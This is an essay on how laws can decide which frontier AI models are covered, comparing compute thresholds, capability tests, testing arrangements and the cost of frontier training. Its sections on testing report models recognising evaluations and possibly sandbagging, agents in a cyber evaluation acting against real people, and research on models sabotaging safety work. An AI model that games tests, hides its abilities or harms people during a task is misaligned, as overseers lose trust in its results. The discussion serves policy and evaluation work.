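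Some expect this yearly review to raise the threshold, and others expect it to lower it. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a remedy for "scope creep", in which cheaper computing brings more and more developers under the law. The Carnegie Endowment presents it as a response to algorithmic advances that produce riskier models with less compute. The law does not rank these aims. It also leaves the decision with the Legislature, so delay is likely. If the department recommends a new figure on 1 January 2027 and legislators enact it with effect from January 2028, the figure will rest on evidence at least a year old, and the compute needed for a given capability may have fallen sixfold in that time.

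Delegating the decision to a regulator shortens the delay. Harned points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware makes large runs cheaper and can be a reason to raise it, so the Commission has wide discretion. This makes planning harder for developers, who schedule training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. A legislature could narrow the discretion by stating the goal, such as continuing to cover any model as capable as those that first caused concern.

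Automatic indexing removes the discretion, but it needs a reliable index. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, under the text in AGORA. Governments already publish inflation figures, but they have no comparable index of algorithmic efficiency. The estimates in the previous section range from no yearly gain to a 50-fold one. Over two years, a formula based on those estimates could leave a 10^26 threshold where it was or cut it to 4 × 10^22. An index based on the price of computing would be more reliable, but it would raise the threshold. If the amount of compute that $100 million buys doubles every 2.1 years, it grows by about 39% a year, even before any adjustment for inflation.

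Delegation looks like the best of these methods for a threshold that only selects models for reporting or testing, because a regulator can correct a mistake quickly and covering too many models adds only a modest burden. Kumar and Manning point out that as the number of covered models rises, regulators can lighten the duties on less risky models as well as exclude some of them. Heavier duties are more of a reason to leave the decision to legislators.

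### What counts towards the total

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which operations the developer must count. California includes pre-training, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition does not mention generating synthetic data, which the European guidelines count. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^24 to generate training data. The European total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 but kept its present definition, the total there could be 9 × 10^24, too low for the model to qualify.

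Distillation creates a larger gap. Harned describes a company that trains a teacher model with more than 10^25 operations, never offers it in Europe, and uses it to train a smaller student model for the European market. Counting the compute used to generate the student's synthetic training data closes little of this gap. By the formula for inference, a teacher that uses 200 billion parameters per token needs about 4 × 10^23 operations to generate a trillion tokens, or 4% of the European threshold. Training the teacher might have taken a thousand times as much. Harned notes that the strategy could still fail, because the Act also lets regulators judge a model's capabilities by benchmarks and other tools.

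The compute used to train combined models is harder to count. In one experiment that Harned describes, researchers connected six openly available models so that some could read others' answers before writing their own. Together they outperformed GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well people would like the answers. This is little evidence about dangerous abilities, but it shows that developers can improve results without training anything new. Harned also mentions model merging, in which a developer combines parts of several trained models. Counting only the compute used for the merging would give a total close to zero. Adding up the original models' totals could overstate the compute used. Two models fine-tuned from the same base, which itself took 8 × 10^25 operations, would appear to have used at least 1.6 × 10^26, although the base was trained only once.

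These rules weaken one of the arguments for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler reasoned that a developer who evades a threshold by using less compute ends up with a weaker model, but a developer can also move compute into an uncounted category without weakening the model. The European guidelines, for example, exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that was already public, so on a literal reading a developer could avoid counting that compute by publishing its data before training on it. They also exclude failed experiments, and a company might describe an early stage of training as an experiment if nobody checks whether it reused the resulting parameters.

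Counting more kinds of compute would close some of these gaps but make the total harder to verify. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not whether the customer used them to train a model, test an idea or generate synthetic data. Even converting chip-hours to operations depends on the number format and how fully the developer used the chips, which together can change the result about sixfold. To enforce a broad definition, a regulator would need to inspect the developer's training records, losing much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

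## Can obligations be triggered by what a model can do?

If a regulator has to inspect training records to enforce a compute threshold, it might do better to test the finished model. Legislators fear that a model will help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's computers, and testing for those abilities would measure that danger much more directly than counting training operations. A capability trigger would treat a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, or a small model distilled from a dangerous one, like any other model with the same abilities. It would also exempt a developer who used a huge amount of compute but produced a mediocre model.

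In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urges Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, write the legal definition of frontier AI. CAISI would base the definition on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly. The think tank also wants the definition to keep covering relatively few models, which can conflict with basing it on dangerous capabilities. If twenty companies build models that can help make a pathogen, a definition based on danger has to cover all twenty. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones, so it shares the main weakness of a relative threshold.

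### Four versions of the trigger

The easiest capability trigger to write into a statute is a score on a general index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points. ptd starts from the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, which cost roughly $3 billion to $6 billion when the strongest public model scored 169. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, so the 36-point rise to 205 multiplies the Binance loss by about 147, to between $440 billion and $880 billion. That range includes the $700 billion cost of the worst nuclear disaster. ptd admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate,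 but the proposal shows what a rule based on an index score would look like.

A court would find the score itself less certain than it looks. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could say with confidence whether a law with a threshold of 155 applied to it. Scores can also change after a model's release, because the method estimates all models and benchmarks together. That may be why Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and ptd gives it 169. A statute would also have to name the index's publisher. Anthropic's internal version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to the online notes titled *Epoch AI*.

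A second version uses the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve to the agents' successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the index. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A law could cover every model with a horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week, and legislators would understand that threshold more easily than one of 205 points on an index.

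They would still have to choose how reliable the model must be. If β is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% reliability succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, so requiring 80% reliability cuts its measured horizon to a quarter. Critics also doubt that the measure isolates task length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that the short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones demand specialist knowledge of machine learning. That mixture is tolerable if the worry is automated AI research, which involves both long tasks and specialist knowledge of machine learning, but the measure is weak evidence of what a model can do in biology.

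The third version tests for a particular dangerous capability. To test hacking skill, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses simulated multi-step attacks and capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness to find hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on the challenges and a significant improvement on the simulated attacks for that model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. To test for automated AI research, testers can give an agent machine learning engineering problems, as the RE-Bench benchmark does.

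Biology is harder to test safely. One method asks novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the steps in making a weapon, some with the model and some without it. Small trials are often inconclusive. Suppose 4 of 40 people succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +31. If a law took effect at an increase of 10 points, a regulator could not say with any confidence whether this model had reached it.

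In the fourth version, an official designates models after weighing several criteria, as the European Commission can. The official can consider evidence that no single test captures, such as an incident during internal use, and a developer can't escape designation by lowering one score. But the developer also can't predict the outcome, so the quality of the criteria and the right of appeal matter more than they do with a numerical trigger.

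### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already set their own capability triggers, in published safety frameworks that name capabilities that would create intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a typical threshold, which a model reaches if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Some frameworks require a set list of safeguards once a model reaches the threshold, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

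The companies also try to avoid running the most expensive tests on every model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can first compare a new model with an older one that it already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, it usually needs no further testing. Otherwise, the developer tests it on bottlenecks, meaning skills such as laboratory technique that experts think keep novices from making a weapon. Only a model that appears to remove the bottlenecks needs a full simulation of the threat.

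These thresholds would need to be more precise before a legislature could adopt them. Two honest testers could disagree about what "significantly" means, or whether a second-year biology student has a basic technical background. A company can tolerate that vagueness because it interprets its own rule and can rewrite it at any time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants federal law to remove some of that freedom. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that each framework be required to define its thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results and explain why the chosen tests are sufficient. A regulator would then check the framework against minimum standards.

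### Late results and uneven effort

A capability trigger comes too late for duties that apply during training, because test results are available only afterwards. Some evidence emerges only once a model is in use. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, with live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

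Testing can begin before training ends. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring how well a partly trained model predicts scientific text, which gives a continuous signal before ordinary benchmarks become useful. Forecasts can be made even earlier. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six methods of predicting how well agents would score. Some predicted the score directly from training compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then derived the score from it. A law could attach early duties to such a forecast, but a forecast based on training compute would be an indirect compute trigger with the same weaknesses.

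A model's score on a capability test depends on how hard the testers try. They can improve the instructions, add tools, or write software that lets the model check and retry its own work. Researchers call this elicitation. It makes enough difference that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Letting the model use more computation during the test also helps. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). For a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, 100 million tokens take about 10^19 operations, which is a millionth of the European training threshold and less than a criminal group could afford.

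A statute can partly address this by fixing the tools and token budget for the official test and requiring developers to report how scores change as the budget grows. The budget should reflect what a plausible attacker could spend, so it would need regular revision as computation gets cheaper. A capability trigger therefore also goes out of date, though probably more slowly than a fixed threshold of training operations.

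### Benchmarks that stop discriminating

MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, shows how quickly a benchmark can lose its value. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical maximum is around 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

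Saturation is less of a problem for a trigger than for a ranking. A trigger only has to separate models just below a threshold from those just above it. It doesn't matter if later models all get full marks, as long as the test measures a real danger. But testers often build tests that are easier than the real task. The computer networks on which AISI tested Mythos Preview had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. If every new model passes such a test, a law based on it covers them all, including many that pose little risk. AISI concluded that undefended networks would no longer be enough to tell the most capable models apart.

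The usual remedy is to build harder tests, as AISI has done since 2023. Legislators would therefore have to let a regulator replace the official test without changing the law, and the regulator would have to show that passing the new test indicates the same level of danger as passing the old one. Otherwise the threshold could change without anyone deciding to change it.

### Who runs the test

A developer usually knows best how to get good results from its model, but it has a reason not to try if a low score would spare it legal obligations. Outside review does not solve this if the reviewers see only what the company shows them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report for METR. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic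 had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, a regulator could hardly base heavy legal duties on a review that the company could have suppressed. Anthropic has since announced different arrangements for independent evaluators, and METR expects the terms of future reviews to differ.

Governments can run some of the tests themselves. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, or about 15 a year, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Kumar and Manning's central forecast implies 32 new models above 10^25 operations in 2026, about twice that rate.

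Tests of dangerous abilities can also do damage. AISI reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. The agents had internet access so that they could work as an attacker would. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. If a law had made release depend on those tests, Britain would have had to choose between delaying new models for weeks and allowing their release untested.

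ARI expects a shortage of testing capacity rather than expertise. It proposes that government examiners do all the testing at first, with accredited private testers joining once there are enough of them. In the final phase, the developer would choose one private tester for each area of risk and the government would assign another, making it harder for a company to rely on a lenient tester.

### Models that recognise tests

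Models increasingly notice that they may be in a test. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An alignment evaluation examines what a model chooses to do when it has the chance to misbehave. A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, so noticing the test matters only if the model then deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The 96% figure means that testers can no longer assume a model treats the test scenario as real, though it is not evidence of sandbagging.

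Anthropic used a narrower measure. Investigators examined signals inside the model during its behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript for whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts where it had was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how those choices differed from the ones the model would otherwise have made. A regulator would need a measure of that difference, because a model that spots every test but behaves the same way regardless doesn't distort the results.

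Testers with access to a model's internal workings can check directly whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. They suppress the internal signal that corresponds to "this is a test", run the task again and compare the results. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access, and that without it governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. An easier precaution is to make the test more realistic and check whether the model can still tell it is a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants, and studied both their tendency to sabotage safety research and their ability to distinguish the simulation from real use. A law that relied on test results should probably guarantee outside evaluators access to models' internal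 workings, since developers have little reason to volunteer it.

### Choosing which models to test

Even a perfect test would not settle which models must take it. Transformer warned that testing every new model would ruin many start-ups. A two-stage trigger therefore uses a cheap measure, such as training compute, to select models for testing, and only the test results trigger restrictions.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that developers release 200 models in a year and 12 of them are dangerous. A good compute filter selects 20 models for testing, including 10 of the dangerous ones. The test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The filter misses two dangerous models and the test misses one more, so the system catches nine of the 12.

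| Design | Models tested | Dangerous models missed by the filter | Dangerous models missed by the test | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 0 | 1.2 | 18.8 |
| Good compute filter | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Outdated compute filter | 20 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Outdated compute filter plus a cheap benchmark | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

Compared with testing every model, the good filter avoids 180 tests and about 18 false alarms, but lets through roughly two additional dangerous models. If each test costs $1 million, the filter saves $180 million. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage those two models could do.

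The share of dangerous models that the system catches is the filter's success rate multiplied by the test's. In the third row, better algorithms have let half of the dangerous models fall below the compute threshold, so the system catches only 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. A perfect test would raise that to 50%, while a filter that missed no dangerous models would raise it to 90%. Once the filter is out of date, a regulator therefore gains far more from fixing it than from perfecting the test.

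The last row shows one way to fix this. Every developer runs a public benchmark, and any model that scores high also takes the full test, whatever its training compute. In the example, this adds 15 models to the full test, four of them dangerous, and brings the number of dangerous models missed back to three. The benchmark works like the industry's comparison with older models and costs a start-up little.

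An early draft of California's SB 1047 used a version of both ideas. According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, it covered models trained with 10^26 operations and also any model expected to match what that much compute would have achieved in 2024. Because the comparison was with a fixed year, a model that used better algorithms to reach that level with less compute would still have been covered. Opponents attacked the clause as too vague. *Block SB 1047*, published by From the New World, objected that it rested on "multiple unspecified benchmarks", so a small company could not have known whether the bill covered it. Legislators replaced the clause with the test of compute and cost described earlier, though they could have named the benchmarks instead.

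An early draft also let a developer claim an exemption by showing that its model would not have hazardous capabilities. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that a company training a model weaker than one already exempt could have relied on the earlier exemption, so only developers of the most powerful models would have had to make a new case. An expensive model with a narrow purpose could also have qualified. Legislators dropped this exemption too, which made the bill more burdensome for developers of harmless models above the threshold.

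The same dispute resurfaced in June 2026 between Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, both of whom have worked at OpenAI. Achiam faulted standards based on FLOP, and Shavit defended them as a protection for smaller models. The example partly supports both. Without a filter, the developers of 188 harmless models, most of whom are likely to be small, have to pay for a full test, but the outdated filter leaves half of the dangerous models untested. Shavit's point is a reason to have some cheap filter, and compute is an adequate one for a start-up whose runs are far below any threshold. It does not show that compute should be the only trigger for testing, and by late 2026, when models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier, the evidence favoured Achiam on that question.

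### Official discretion

An official who can designate any model could catch those that both stages miss, but that power needs limits. ARI alleges that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The Congressional Research Service describes federal oversight of "covered frontier models" as voluntary, so if ARI is right, officials are blocking releases without a published rule that provides for it. Without published criteria, a developer can't predict whether its model will be blocked or show that it meets the standard, and the public can't tell whether officials acted because a model was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

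ARI's blueprint would still let a few named senior officials halt the development or use of a model in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. EU designation is slower and has lighter consequences, but it too rests on published criteria, and the developer can ask for a reassessment.

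ARI's ordinary trigger would start as 10^26 operations combined with $100 million in yearly spending on training. The regulator would adopt a "workable" capability-based definition later, with technical help from CAISI. ARI strongly objects to unspecified criteria and wants standards based on capabilities, but it does not think a capability definition is ready to be used to decide who is covered.

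### Several measures together

Kaplan encountered a similar problem when considering pacing, in which companies agree on limits and do not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, Kaplan rejects pre-training loss as a sufficient measure on its own and proposes to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. The second and third measures cover dangers that a general index could miss, and using several measures makes cheating harder. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Kaplan concedes that a company could manipulate a capability index too, but says this would be harder than manipulating its loss. Mowshowitz likes loss as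 one measure among several, but worries that companies could easily manipulate it if they do not follow the spirit of the rules.

Kaplan was writing about limits that companies would adopt, but a law would also have to say how the measures combine. Suppose that each of three measures detects 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If a high result on any one measure is enough, the law catches 97% of the dangerous models but also 27% of the harmless ones. If all three must be high, it catches 34% of the dangerous models and almost none of the harmless ones. In practice, a more capable model tends to score higher on all the measures, so the gap between the two rules would be narrower. South Korea's law uses the stricter rule and requires all three of its conditions to be met. The looser rule is better for deciding which models to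 test, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test. A duty to hold back a release should require agreement between measures, or a decision by an official who has to explain it.

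## Do high training costs keep the number of frontier developers small?

Choosing a trigger would be much easier if only a handful of companies could afford to build a dangerous model. Almost any kind of threshold, if legislators set it high enough, would cover only those companies. Toner and Fist made an early version of this argument in 2023. They expected that, if AI development continued as it had in recent years, new capabilities would first appear in models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

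Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Being the first to reach a new level of capability is very expensive.
2. Only a few firms can pay for it.
3. The gravest risks appear first at that level.
4. Therefore, rules that bind only those few firms cover the gravest risks.

The premises concern the first firms to reach a new level, but the conclusion covers anyone who might cause harm at that level, including firms that get there later. The argument therefore holds only if the later firms are harmless or arrive after society has had time to prepare.

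### From operations to dollars

The rental cost of a training run depends on the price of a chip-hour and the number of useful operations a chip completes in that hour:

cost = FLOP ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or roughly 40% of its 16-bit peak. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 operations takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 6.9 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that run costs about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million.

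Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what a large customer now pays for compute. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it ran that many around the clock for six months, it paid about $1.70 per H100-hour. The true price was probably lower because the company was adding chips, though Epoch AI's chip estimate could be off by 30% or 40%.

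Owning the chips may be even cheaper than renting them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 corresponded to about 1.74 million H100s, or some 920,000 per gigawatt. Spreading the building cost over five years and adding the running cost gives about $1.06 per chip-hour, before interest and profit. Training in an 8-bit number format can also roughly double the speed of the arithmetic.

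| Assumptions | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | GPT-6 Astra (about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour, 4 × 10^14 operations a second | $14 million | $139 million | $1.3 billion |
| $1.50 an hour, same speed | $10 million | $104 million | $980 million |
| $1 an hour, 8 × 10^14 operations a second | $3.5 million | $35 million | $330 million |

Even on the assumptions in the top row, a well-funded start-up could pay for a 10^26 FLOP run, so the cost of the run alone won't keep the number of developers small at the threshold that California, New York and Illinois chose. Cost is a bigger obstacle for the largest runs. At the speed in the top row, Astra would have occupied 300,000 H100s for three months, about a sixth of OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's next big pre-training run, which the company has put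 off until January 2027, will take around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would cost about $2 billion on the same assumptions.

### Costs outside the final run

Before a final run, a developer trains many smaller models to compare designs and data. Some large runs go wrong and have to be restarted or abandoned. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other companies. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In 2025 it split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development. If that split still holds, research and development gets about $25 billion, and Astra's final run took at most about 5% of that.

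The contrast is sharper at Anthropic, which spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. It trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, so each of those final training runs cost less than about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's compute spending. Much of that spending went to answering customers' questions, but even a small fraction of it would exceed the cost of a final run.

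Staff and data add to these costs. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that chips and staff had each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, while energy made up only 2% to 6% of the total. They found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Astra passed $1 billion in 2026 under the highest-cost assumptions in the table, but is still well short of it under the lowest-cost ones. More recent figures for staff costs are hard to find. Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending.

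The argument is therefore right that being first to reach a new level of capability is very expensive, but most of the money goes into the research behind a model. A compute threshold measures only the final training run, which is a small part of the total cost and a poor predictor of the rest.

### Who can pay

Five companies stand out for the number of chips they use. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's central estimates ranged from the equivalent of 615,000 H100s at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to 1.74 million at OpenAI, with Meta's AI laboratory, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in between.

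Scarce hardware does not explain why there are so few frontier developers. Epoch AI concluded that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A newcomer with enough money could rent compute too.

How much money a new developer would need depends on how quickly it found customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. On those figures, it reached the frontier using about $10 billion of its investors' money, because customers paid for most of its other costs. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times the figure a year earlier. Plenty of large companies could afford to lose $10 billion, but a newcomer with a second-rate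 model would struggle to earn that much revenue. Staying at the frontier also costs much more than reaching it did. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more.

In 2025 Kumar and Manning expected a growing number of developers to train models at the largest scale, and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals. The largest model's share of all the compute used to train notable models had fallen from 46% in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, to 15% in 2022, which left room for more competitors. Of the three recent arrivals, only xAI has kept up in compute so far. The seven largest training runs in Epoch AI's database all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, according to Our World in Data. Anthropic may be missing only because it keeps its figures secret.

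The leaders also need customers to keep paying a premium. One AI investor told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that open-source models might eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. If customers pay enough for the hardest queries, the leaders can still fund the next model. The newsletter Interconnects is more optimistic about the leaders, arguing that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Few firms can afford to lead at present, but that number could rise or fall.

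### Following costs less than leading

A follower needs much less money because it can copy published methods, skip ideas that failed for others, and use better algorithms and cheaper chips. Under the central estimate, algorithms become six times more efficient each year. Compute per dollar also grows 39% a year, so the cost of training a model of a given ability falls to about an eighth each year. A $139 million run would cost about $17 million a year later and $2 million after two years.

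Data from Epoch AI allow a comparison between earlier closed models and later open-weight ones with similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Earlier model | FLOP | Score | Later open-weight model | FLOP | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 | 3 months |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | 7 months |
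| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | 6 months |

At $2 a chip-hour, GPT-5's final training run would have cost about $92 million, and the run for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, would have cost $8 million. The true ratios may be smaller, because Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative and outsiders tend to overestimate the compute of efficient developers. Grok 4 used far more compute than GPT-5 but scored lower, which suggests that xAI trained it inefficiently. Still, both of the later models used less than the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5.

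Chinese companies have kept up despite earning much less. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI.

### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

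The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it has fallen further behind each day since, because no open-weight model has beaten it. Averages over a longer period are steadier. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, between January and May 2026. All these figures are measured from public release dates. As Raschka notes, companies may have had equally good private models earlier, so their real lead could be longer.

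The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. This may be because developers of open models tune them to well-known tests or accidentally train on the questions. If so, general indexes built largely from public benchmarks make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

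For hacking, the lag is longer than Raschka's three months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In May 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and Barry's estimate is at the bottom of that range.

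### The falling cost of running a model

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running models to reach a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The estimate doesn't cover training costs, so a regulator can use it to judge how quickly a capability becomes cheap to use once somebody has built it, but not how many companies can build it.

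Other estimates of the same trend vary widely. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, including 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of only five- to tenfold a year, partly because it measured the cost of completing a whole benchmark, whereas Epoch AI measured the price per token. Reasoning models generate far more tokens. If a new model costs half as much per token but generates four times as many, each answer costs twice as much.

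The low cost of running a model matters most for the assumption that developers who catch up later are harmless. An attacker who can download a model has to pay only to run it, not to train it.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The most famous case of a developer catching up cheaply dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. News reports said that DeepSeek had trained it for less than $6 million, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors wondered whether AI developers would need so many chips.

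The figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek multiplied V3's 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.6 million. The chip-hours are plausible, as the first section showed, and the paper stated openly that the total excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The total also left out salaries and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. If the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, as Epoch AI estimated for R1-Zero, it would have added roughly $1 million.

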